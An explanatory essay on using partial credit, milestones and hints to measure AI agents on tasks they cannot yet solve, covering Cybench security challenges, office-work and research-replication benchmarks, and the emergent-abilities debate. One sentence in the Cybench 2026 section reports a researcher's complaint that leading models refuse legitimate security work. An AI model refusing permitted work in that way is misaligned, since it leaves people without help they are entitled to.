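# Partial credit, milestones and hints as measures of AI progress on tasks not yet solved

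## Why pass/fail scores say little about unsolved tasks

Most tests of AI use pass/fail scores, giving an attempt 1 if the system completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. When every system fails, every score is 0, and the evaluator cannot tell a system that got stuck at the start from one that stopped just short of the end. A graded score, meaning any score that can differ between two failed attempts, can measure systems on tasks they cannot yet complete. In AI safety, the main reason for wanting one is advance notice. Some developers and governments have set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they say they will act, for instance by adding safeguards. They need time to prepare, and they cannot estimate how much they have when every score is 0.

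The systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and agents built on them. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can act, see the result and act again. Its behaviour varies between runs, so evaluators usually let it try a task several times. The solve rate is the share of independent attempts in which it completes the whole task without help.

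Many graded scores give partial credit for the parts of a task that an attempt got right even though it failed overall. To award this credit, the evaluator usually divides the task into subtasks, each with its own question or check. A milestone is a subtask that the evaluator assumes is on the way to the solution, usually in a fixed order. That assumption can be wrong, because an agent may find a route that skips the milestone, or reach the milestone and be no closer to a solution. Other graded scores measure how much help a system needs. The help comes as hints, which are pieces of information about the solution given before or during an attempt. A system that succeeds after one small hint ranks above one that needs five.

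### What zero successes leave open

When every system scores zero, the test cannot distinguish between them, which testers call a floor effect. The problem is partly that a small number of attempts cannot rule out a substantial solve rate. If an agent's true solve rate is *s*, the chance that it fails ten attempts in a row is (1 − *s*)^10. That chance falls to 5% when *s* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, which is the usual 95% upper bound. An agent that fails all ten attempts could therefore still have a true solve rate of one in four.

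A hundred straight failures lower the upper bound on the solve rate to 3%. That is a lot of attempts if each takes many hours, and 3% may still be too high to ignore. Anyone who can afford to run an agent with that solve rate a thousand times should expect about thirty successes. More attempts also don't help compare systems that all have very low solve rates. An agent that solves a task once in ten thousand attempts is a hundred times better than one that solves it once in a million, but both will score zero in any test an evaluator is likely to pay for.

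### Two five-step tasks

Whether a graded score helps depends on how the task's difficulty is spread over its steps. Suppose a task has five steps in a fixed order, and failing a step ends the attempt. If the agent passes step *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the solve rate is the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅. A simple graded score is the average share of steps finished. An attempt gets credit for a step only if it passed all the earlier ones, so this average is (*p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂ + … + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅)/5.

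In the "even" task below, the agent is equally likely to succeed at every step. In the "bottleneck" task, four steps are easy and the last is very hard.

| Task | Chance of passing each step | Average share of steps finished | Solve rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 30% | 9% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Even | 50% | 19% | 3% | 73% |
| Even | 80% | 54% | 33% | 2% |
| Bottleneck | 95% four times, then 1% | 71% | 0.8% | 92% |
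| Bottleneck | 95% four times, then 50% | 79% | 41% | 0.5% |

The even task shows why graded scores are useful. As the agent improves from 30% to 50% per step, its solve rate stays so low that an evaluator with ten attempts will probably see only failures at both levels. The average share of steps finished about doubles, from 9% to 19%, so an evaluator who tracks it can see progress well before the solve rate reaches 33%. However, this measure is noisier than the table suggests. With ten attempts, the standard error on the 19% figure is about 8 points, not much smaller than the improvement itself. An evaluator needs around forty attempts at each level to be fairly sure that the agent has improved.

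Partial credit is a poor guide to the solve rate when a task has a bottleneck, a step so much harder than the rest that it alone decides whether the agent completes the task. In the bottleneck task, the agent finishes 71% of the steps on average but succeeds only once in 120 attempts. On the even task, an average of 54% goes with one success in three, so a reader used to that task would expect far more successes at 71%. If the agent's success rate on the last step then rises from 1% to 50%, the solve rate rises fiftyfold, but the graded score rises by only 8 points. The score could not have risen much more, because the last step carries a fifth of the points and only 81% of attempts reach it. Even an agent that always passed the last step would score 87%.

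The average share of steps an agent finishes also depends on the order of the same five steps. If the hard step comes first instead of last, the solve rate stays at 0.8%, but the average share finished falls from 71% to about 1%, because nearly every attempt ends at that step. If the agent's chance of completing the hard first step then rises to 50%, the average share rises to 45%.

Recording each step separately shows where the attempts end, but the floor effect reappears at the bottleneck. Of ten attempts at the bottleneck task, about eight reach the last step. If all eight fail there, the 95% upper bound on the agent's chance of passing that step is 31%, hardly more informative than the 26% for the whole task. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps, as researchers at Google DeepMind have done with milestones, has the same problem whenever there is a step that no attempt has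 passed.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A version of this problem appears when language models of different sizes are compared. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models performed no better than chance and large models suddenly performed better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which implies that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Several examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. On its arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

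A chance-level score is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether a model needs a new design or more scale. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used, when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without that redesign.

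Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring itself produced the jumps. If a long answer counts only when every character is right, small improvements may not show in the score until a model gets whole answers right. On six BIG-bench tasks, they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer more probability. They confirmed a finding by BIG-bench's creators that the loss was already improving in small models whose ordinary scores were near chance. Still, Wei and colleagues called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also could not use the loss to predict how large a model had to be before its ordinary score rose sharply. Likewise, a graded score can improve steadily for years without making it possible to predict when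 a model will first solve the task.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) put much more weight on the scoring. They assume that a model gets each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right with probability *p*, which rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has *L* tokens and scores 1 only when all are right, accuracy is roughly *p*^*L*. For a long answer, accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply as *p* rises, while the expected number of wrong tokens, about *L*(1 − *p*), falls steadily. This is more or less the even task with digits in place of steps, except that a wrong digit does not end the attempt.

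"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When answers were four or five digits long and scored as simply right or wrong, the ability appeared suddenly as model size increased. The same outputs improved smoothly with size when scored by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an answer into the right one. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on all-or-nothing accuracy, which showed that its earlier apparent score of zero was due to too few problems.

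Schaeffer and colleagues examined published claims about models they could not query. Over 92% of the jumps that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand in BIG-bench appeared under two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice mark that is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the argument in a general form that applies beyond arithmetic: a model of scale *s* has a hidden score *Z*ₛ, and the benchmark reports only the probability that *Z*ₛ exceeds a pass mark τ. The reported figure can therefore rise sharply while *Z*ₛ moves past τ at a steady rate.

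Some jumps remain even under a finer score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two broad multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score. All three measures began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures of a model's output, which are hard to attribute to a pass mark. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

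The scoring seems to explain a large part of the jumps reported in 2022, but not all of them. It is less clear how far this applies to agents. The 2023 paper treats each token as equally hard and independent of the others. It says that the independence assumption is false, but good enough to reproduce the shape of the curves. The digits in a sum are probably similar in difficulty, but the steps of a long software or security task may not be, and the bottleneck task may be the better guide there.

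### Older attempts in educational testing

Schools faced the same problem long before AI researchers did. A pass/fail test that children take without help separates those who can solve a problem alone from those who cannot, but it doesn't show the differences within the second group. Educational researchers have tried both remedies, partial credit and measured help, and there are past results for each.

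The standard reference for partial credit is the partial credit model of the psychometrician Geoff Masters (1982). In this model, a person's chance of completing a given step of a problem depends on the person's ability and the difficulty of that step. A test could then give one point per completed step and still place everybody on a single scale of ability. The model is attractive for scoring unfinished work because it appears to yield a difficulty for each step along with the score.

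*Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* (Verhelst and Verstralen, 2008) shows that the model's difficulty estimate for one step depends on the step after it. The model compares people who score *j* with people who score *j* − 1, and the number who score *j* depends on how many went on to complete the next step. The paper gives the example of a problem for 15-year-olds that begins with an addition and a division. The third step is a square root in one version and, in the other, an integral that only a few mathematically gifted students could do. In the example, among students of the same ability, 10% score nothing, 45% manage only the addition, and 45% get through the division in either version. Two thirds of those who get through the division can also take the square root, but practically none can do the integral. Fitted to these figures, the model rates the same division as easier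 in the version with the integral, because practically all the students who get through the division stop there, compared with about a third in the other version.

In the same invented example, students earn 55% of the points on average for the square root problem, and 30% of them solve it. For the integral, they earn 45% on average, and one in 100,000 solves it. The average scores differ by only ten points, even though the first problem is fairly ordinary and the second is nearly impossible.

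Verhelst and Verstralen recommend a different model for problems that people solve in steps. It treats each step as a separate item, which a person attempts only after passing the previous one, and estimates each step's difficulty from the people who reached it. The two five-step tasks above have this structure. However, the model can't estimate the difficulty of the hardest step unless at least some people pass that step.

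The other remedy is dynamic assessment, which means testing children while giving them help and recording the effect. Joseph Campione and Ann Brown used graduated prompts. A child who answered wrongly got a series of prewritten hints, each more explicit than the last, and the score reflected how much of this help the child needed. *Dynamic assessment* (Campione and Brown, 1985) presented the approach with some initial data. People usually repeat the figures as reported in *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System* (Feng and Heffernan, 2010), which says the hint-based score correlated at 0.60 with how much children learned between a test before the teaching and a test after it, against 0.45 for an ordinary test of ability. Squaring the correlations, the hint-based score explains about 36% of the variation in learning, against 20% for the ability test. The difference is real if it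 holds up, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The hint-based score also predicts how much a child would gain, which is not quite the same as whether the child would later solve a particular problem alone.

Feng and Heffernan used records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor that breaks a problem into smaller questions or offers hints when a student gets stuck. They tried to predict the scores of 1,392 Massachusetts eighth-graders on the state test at the end of the year. One prediction used only right and wrong answers to the main problems. The other also used the smaller questions, the hints, the number of attempts and the time taken. To keep the comparison fair, they allowed 40 minutes of student work for each, so the second prediction used about half as many main problems or fewer.

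It still did somewhat better, explaining 24% of the variation rather than 17% in the first year's data, and 43% rather than 38% in the second. But when the first year's formula was tested on students whose data had not been used to fit it, the average error fell only from 9.01 points to 8.7, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.10). Correct answers to the smaller questions, a form of partial credit, were one of the two strongest predictors in both years. The number of hints was the last of four measures to enter the formula in the first year, and it dropped out in the second. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the smaller questions rather than from counting hints.

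It is also unclear how much each hint should count. Lecture slides from Temple University describe scoring a child by the inverse of the number of hints needed, so that two hints give 0.5 and three give 0.33. The slides also note the standard complaint that some hints help more than others, and that nobody knows whether going from three hints to two is the same improvement as going from two to one. The formula alone makes the first change add 0.17 to the score and the second add 0.5. Evaluators who now give language models hints in levels face the same problem. Forty years on, the usefulness of such measures in education is also unsettled. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* finds some evidence that dynamic tests predict outcomes, but leaves open whether knowing how much support a student needed improves the prediction of grades and test scores.

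Any graded score for AI systems raises two questions. The first is whether the score rises before the solve rate does. Answering this requires a series of increasingly capable systems, the later of which complete the task. The second is whether the size of the score shows how close a system is to success, so that 70% means roughly the same thing on different tasks.

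## Cybench: three scores for the same security challenges

Cybench scores the same tasks with and without partial credit, and later models have solved all the challenges their developer tested them on, so it can help show whether partial credit gave early signs of that success. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions for security professionals. In these competitions, teams look for a weakness in a purpose-built program or server and use it to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The fastest human team took 2 minutes to solve the easiest challenge and 24 hours 54 minutes to solve the hardest.

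An agent gets a short description of the challenge and some files, and can run commands on a Linux machine. It scores 1 if it submits the flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands. Zhang and colleagues expected most challenges to be too hard for the models of the time, so they also divided each one into subtasks, 171 in all, each with a question that has a known answer. The early questions are about the route to the flag, such as which file contains a certain flaw, and the last is always "What is the flag?" For each question, the agent gets a few steps and one answer, then moves on whether or not it was right.

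This gives three scores:

- *Unguided performance* is 1 if the agent gets the flag without seeing any subtasks, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over challenges, it is the solve rate.
- *Subtask-guided performance* is 1 if the agent answers the final subtask correctly after going through the earlier ones, and 0 otherwise. It ignores whether the earlier answers were right.
- *Subtask performance* is the fraction of the subtasks that the agent answers correctly, including the final one.

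Zhang and colleagues illustrate the scores with a run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a challenge with five subtasks. The model answered the second question wrongly and the other four correctly, so its subtask performance was 4/5 and its subtask-guided performance was 1. It evidently didn't need to answer the second question correctly to get the flag, partly because that question was which file contained a flaw, and the third question included the file's name.

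The questions therefore serve as both hints and a way to give credit. In the five-step tasks above, failing a step ended the attempt, but here an agent that fails one subtask gets a fresh start on the next, often with extra information. A subtask score of 80% means the agent answered four fifths of the questions while being guided through the challenge, which may be quite different from getting four fifths of the way alone.

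### Eight models in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, giving each one attempt per mode. An unguided agent had up to 15 steps for the whole challenge, and a guided agent had up to 5 for each subtask. A step is one response from the model, usually containing one command. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
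| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Each score puts a different model first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges without guidance, GPT-4o solved the most with guidance, and o1-preview answered the largest share of subtasks. Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral and Gemini tied at 7.5% unguided, but Llama had the highest subtask score of the three. With guidance, it also solved three times as many challenges as either of the others.

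The order of the top models is weak evidence of which is better, though. Each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over o1-preview without guidance is seven challenges to four. Even if Sonnet solved the same four and three more, two equally good models would show a difference that lopsided a quarter of the time by chance. The subtask score is based on more questions, but o1-preview leads there by only 2.9 points. o1-preview also had a higher output limit, which Zhang and colleagues raised from 2,000 tokens to 32,768 because the model often returned nothing under the lower limit.

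Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral and Gemini each solved one fewer challenge with guidance than without it, even though guidance should make a challenge easier. Unequal step budgets may partly explain this. With about four subtasks per challenge, a guided agent had around 21 steps in total, compared with 15 for an unguided agent, but it could use only five of them on the final question. If it needed eight steps to get the flag, even knowing where to look, it would run out. The agent's memory also held only the opening prompt and its last three steps, so it could lose track of its work on earlier questions.

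Chance is the other likely reason, and a second experiment supports it. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with four versions of the agent, giving them three attempts per challenge and keeping the best result. In all eight combinations of model and agent, the guided score was at least as high as the unguided one. They did not repeat the test for Mixtral or Gemini, but a difference of one challenge in a single attempt is weak evidence that guidance lowered their scores.

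The extra attempts raised partial credit considerably. With the original agent, GPT-4o's subtask score rose from 28.7% to 40.1%, above Claude 3 Opus's single-attempt score of 36.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 43.9% to 51.1%, while its unguided score stayed at 17.5%. Comparing a best-of-three subtask score with a single-attempt one could therefore show an apparent gain of 7 to 11 points with no change in the model.

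Scores also depended on how the agent used its tools. GPT-4o's subtask score was 40.1% with the original agent, which sent separate commands, but 27.1% with a version that typed into a live terminal. This was partly because GPT-4o often left out the line break needed to run a command, and in one attempt it took eight more steps to correct the mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not have this problem. With the live terminal, it succeeded on the final step more often, with a guided score of 27.5% against 17.5% (four more flags), but earned slightly less partial credit, with a subtask score of 49.1% against 51.1%.

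The 2024 scores suggest that the bottleneck was the final subtask, getting the flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 43.9% of all subtasks in a single attempt but only 15% of the final ones. Given the final subtasks' share of the points, it must have answered roughly half of the earlier ones. o1-preview answered 10% of the final subtasks and, by the same calculation, nearly 60% of the earlier ones. On the hardest challenge, no model could carry out the solution even after a subtask pointed to the right technique.

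### From 17.5% to 100%

Scores on whole challenges then rose quickly. TakeOverBench, a website that collects benchmark results relevant to AI takeover, lists 35% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 38% for Claude Opus 4, both released in May 2025, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Anthropic reports its own results for later models in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April. An online transcription of the card, on its page *Cybench*, gives average single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 challenges and ran each one 10 times for Mythos Preview and 30 times for each of the other models. According to *Section 3* of the transcription, Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its strongest models.

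The best published score went from 17.5% to 100% in under two years. Some of that rise probably comes from more generous testing, since 15 steps was a tight limit and evaluators have since used very different ones. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) allows three submissions per challenge and averages three runs over 39 challenges. *CAIRN* (2026) gives agents up to five hours and lets them resubmit after learning that an answer was wrong. Anthropic found that models several generations older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 also performed impressively when it ran its evaluations many times. But repeated attempts can't explain the 100%, because that score is an average over single attempts.

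The 2024 subtask scores showed that the models could make some progress on challenges they failed. But the scores came from a single round of testing, so they could not show how fast the solve rate would rise. Comparing the eight models would not have helped either. A straight line fitted to their subtask and unguided scores predicts that a model answering 100% of the subtasks would solve only 24% of the challenges without guidance. The actual relationship has to bend sharply upwards somewhere above a subtask score of 50%, and no 2024 model scored high enough to show where.

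Only one result hints that the subtask score anticipated later progress. o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, ranked first on subtasks but tied for third on whole challenges. Many of the strongest later models reason this way, so someone who trusted the subtask score might have expected more from the approach than the solve rates suggested. But this is one model with a small lead and a larger output limit, and it is easy to pick out in hindsight.

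Easier challenges with ordinary pass/fail scores may have been a better indication of the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that Claude models went from solving less than a quarter of a set of high-school security challenges to solving nearly all of them in less than a year. The report also covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which preceded the 2025 models above, so this evidence of fast improvement was available before most of the rise on Cybench. It could not show whether models would improve as quickly on harder challenges.

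### Back to the subtasks in 2026

Zhang and colleagues introduced subtasks because whole challenges were too hard. In October 2026, Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, returned to them because whole challenges had become too easy to separate the strongest models. He works at Alias Robotics, a security company that makes several of the models he tested, including the one with the highest score. His earlier comparisons had used whole challenges, of which the best systems now solved more than 80%. The two protocols differ in almost every respect:

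| | Whole challenges | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 33 challenges | 171 subtasks from 40 challenges |
| Attempts | Best of three | One |
| Steps allowed | 300 per attempt | 5 per subtask |
| What earns credit | The flag | An exact answer to each question |
| Highest score | 85% (alias3) | 56.1% (alias3-max) |

The new protocol works as intended for small models. The paper's main subject is alias3-micro, a model with about 4 billion parameters that Alias Robotics trained further for security work. It answered 36 of the 171 subtasks (21.1%), while the general-purpose model it started from answered 13 (7.6%). That difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. On whole challenges with the same small budget, both models might well have scored near zero.

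The best system solves 85% of whole challenges but only 56.1% of their subtasks, mainly because it is allowed far more steps on whole challenges. Three attempts of 300 steps allow up to 900 steps per challenge, about forty times the 21 or so that the subtask protocol allows. An agent working on a whole challenge can follow a wrong idea for an hour, notice the mistake and start again, but with five steps per subtask it may run out of steps before it has read the files.

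Taking the best of three attempts raises the whole-challenge score further. If an agent's chance of success in one attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. At *p* = 44% this is 82%, the share of the 33 challenges that GPT-5.5 solved under the older protocol. Its single-attempt rate could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if all the challenges were equally hard for it, to 82%, if it solved the same ones on every attempt.

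The scoring rules also favour whole challenges over subtasks. An agent gets full credit for reaching the flag, even by a route the subtasks do not cover or without being able to name the flaw it used. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the flag counts even if it only appears in the output of a command, whereas the agent has to submit its answers to the other questions. It loses a point on the subtask score for each wrong or missing answer, even if it did not need that answer to reach the flag.

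When the budget is the same, the subtask score is higher than the full-challenge score, as usual. In the run where alias3-max scored 56.1% on subtasks, it completed only 13 of 40 full challenges, or 33%. Mayoral-Vilches then repeated the test with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. The subtask count rose from 96 to 97, and he concluded that extended thinking made no significant difference. The number of full challenges completed rose from 13 to 17. With one run each, that increase could be chance, but if it was real, partial credit would have hidden it.

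Some of the low scores reflect the test conditions more than security skills. Kolibri-1, an open model with 78 billion parameters, scored 5.3%. It ran out of steps without answering on 117 of the 171 subtasks, and 22% of its commands repeated the one before. It would have had 4 correct answers instead of 9 under the benchmark's original rule for extracting answers from its text. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.2%, although its predecessor Opus 4.6 had solved every whole challenge Anthropic gave it. Mayoral-Vilches does not explain that result. Refusals could be part of the reason, since he complains elsewhere in the paper that leading models refuse legitimate security work. The five-step limit could also have contributed, as could the run covering only 38 of the 40 challenges.

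The highest subtask score was 46.8% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2026, both from a single attempt with five steps per subtask. The best score on whole challenges rose from 17.5% to 100% over the same period, so the subtask scores alone would make progress look slow. The two subtask scores are not strictly comparable. The 2024 score is an average over challenges, while the 2026 score counts every subtask equally, which gives more weight to challenges with many subtasks. The 2026 agent could also keep far more of its earlier work in memory, which should have helped it, but the 2026 test covered only a few of the leading models and ran them without extended thinking. Even so, a five-step limit probably lowers the score of any model that needs time to explore, and a score limited in this way can stay near the middle of the scale long after models can solve the whole task.

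## Weighted checklists for office work and research replication

A security challenge ends with a flag that the agent either finds or doesn't. Most office work and research has no single answer like this, so evaluators grade it with a rubric, a list of criteria that an attempt passes or fails one by one. Cybench counted the subtasks within each challenge equally, but rubrics usually give some criteria more weight than others. The evaluator has to choose these weights, for example by making filling in a tax form worth five points and asking the right colleague about it worth three.

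### Half the score for finishing

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company and gave agents 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, administration and similar work. The agents use the company's files and websites, and can message colleagues played by a language model. Each task has several checkpoints worth points, and the graded score is

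*S* = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

One task is to set up JanusGraph, a database program. Copying the code earns 1 point, building the program earns 3, and running it as a server earns 2. An agent that builds the program but can't get the server running has 4 of the 6 points. Its score is halved because the task is unfinished, so it gets 0.5 × 4/6 = 0.33. If it also gets the server running, it scores 1. The last checkpoint therefore adds two thirds of the full score, though it is worth only a third of the points. Any unfinished attempt scores below 0.5.

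At launch, the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a solve rate of 24.0% and a graded score of 34.4%. The second figure partly repeats the first, because half of it depends on full completion. Undoing this weighting shows that the model earned an average of 44.8% of the points over all tasks, and about 27% on the tasks it failed. A later version of the paper adds Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a solve rate of 30.3% and a graded score of 39.3%. By the same calculation, it earned about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed. Gemini finished more tasks than Claude but got no further on the rest, perhaps because those were harder on average. GPT-4o, with a solve rate of 8.6%, earned about 18% on its failed tasks, so partial credit separates weak models from strong ones. But the graded score ranks the commercial models in the same order as the solve rate.

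The newest result is harder to interpret because it could be either a solve rate or a graded score. In October 2026, AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, a page that compares models' scores and prices, ranked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first of nine models with 52.4%, labelled "The Agent Company score". If this is the graded score, and the model earned 27% of the points on the tasks it failed, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, its solve rate would be about 45%. Either way, the solve rate has probably risen well above the 24.0% at launch.

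### How two scores can rank models differently

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, found a case where the two scores disagree. The benchmark has 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as paying suppliers or dividing assets between partners. In half of them, the agent gets a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated colleague also answers questions, approves payments and changes instructions. Four models made eight attempts at each task, which gives 200 attempts per model in each setting. These are the results for single assignments:

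| Model | Mean score | Solve rate | Attempts with zero, partial and full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 71, 19, 110 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 95, 28, 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 112, 4, 84 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 121, 11, 68 |

Sol leads on both measures, but Gemini is ahead of Opus on mean score and behind it on solve rate. Some criteria are mandatory, and an attempt that fails any of them scores zero. For single assignments, the mandatory criteria are making the right main decision and carrying out the actions that follow from it, which together are worth 50–60% of the score. An attempt that passes these but fails a smaller criterion keeps most of its points. The means imply that such attempts scored about 0.9 on average.

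Gemini had 28 of these near misses, which added about 26 points to its total across 200 attempts, while Opus had only four, which added less than 4 points. Opus's seven additional full successes weren't enough to make up the 22-point difference. Opus was more consistent, solving six tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini solved none every time. However, Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus.

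The reversal may not hold on other tasks. The 95% interval for the mean score runs from 0.363 to 0.662 for Gemini and from 0.282 to 0.596 for Opus. For the solve rate, it is 25.5–52.0% for Gemini and 26.5–58.0% for Opus. The intervals are wide because there are only 25 tasks, and repeating each one eight times does little to show how a model would perform on others. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Rupawalla found support only for Sol's lead over Grok and Opus on mean score, and over Grok on solve rate.

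### 72.6% and 20.6% on the same benchmark

Scores are easier to misread when a developer publishes a partial score and an evaluator publishes a solve rate. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim when the receipts are spread over an inbox and a bank account. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the average task has 27 checkpoints. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a solve rate of 20.6%. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports 72.6% for that model on the same benchmark and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

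According to a summary by Tabbit, OpenAI's table labels its 72.6% as a partial score, so comparing it with the 20.6% figure does not show that agents went from failing most of these tasks to completing most of them within a few months. The partial score for Opus 4.8 was 54.8%, so the gap on the same measure is about 18 points, not 52. Even that comparison is loose, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only its "offline set" of tasks.

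Astra's solve rate can't be worked out from its partial score either. Four of the set-ups in *OSWorld 2.0* had almost identical partial scores, between 48.9% and 49.5%, but their solve rates ranged from 13.0% to 18.5%:

| Set-up | Partial score | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 48.9% | 18.2% |
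| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 49.3% | 18.5% |

The range in solve rates is about six tasks out of 108, so some of it may be chance. Partial credit is more useful for telling weaker models apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about four more tasks than MiniMax M3 (8.3% against 4.6%), but its partial score was nearly twice as high (41.5% against 22.3%).

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation increases partial credit but not completion, but its own figures seem to contradict this. Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was about 1.1 times as high, and its solve rate was more than 1.5 times as high. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of extra computation, because these are different models.

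The two measures can also move together quite regularly. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored answers to 615 business questions twice, once under standard scoring and once with credit only for a complete answer. Four of the seven models came from OpenAI:

| Model | Standard score | Complete answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 32.4% |
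| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |

For all seven models, the share of complete answers is within five percentage points of the standard score raised to the fifth power. Schaeffer and colleagues used this type of curve for answers of several tokens. The exponent here corresponds to five parts per answer, but the curve can fit even if the real questions don't have five parts. Someone who had fitted it to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 could have made a good guess at GPT-5's share of complete answers from its standard score. They would have needed this estimate less than most evaluators do, since there was no floor effect: even GPT-4 Turbo gave some complete answers.

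### PaperBench's trees of criteria

The most elaborate of these rubrics come from OpenAI. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and has to write all the code itself, including a script that reproduces the results. It may not look at the original code and doesn't see the rubric. The evaluators then run the script on a fresh machine and grade the output. They wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria.

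Each rubric is a tree. The root stands for replicating the whole paper, the branches for parts of that work, and the leaves for single criteria. A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every other item gets the weighted average of the items directly below it, and the score at the root is the score for the paper. Here is a small invented tree with three branches:

| Branch | Weight | Leaves | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
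| Code | 2 | New method written (weight 3): pass. Comparison method written (weight 1): fail | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Running | 1 | New method runs (weight 1): pass. Comparison method runs (weight 1): fail | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Results | 1 | New method beats the comparison method (weight 1): fail | 0 |

The root score is (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.5. A leaf's share of the total is the product of the shares along its path to the root, so writing the new method is worth 2/4 × 3/4 = 37.5%. If the evaluator had given the results branch a weight of 2 and the code branch a weight of 1, the same work would have scored 0.31.

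The real rubrics have the same three types of leaf. Code criteria are met if the code looks like a correct implementation, execution criteria if it ran, and result criteria if the output agrees with the paper. Replication means matching the paper's results, but only 566 of the 8,316 criteria (7%) are result criteria. Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

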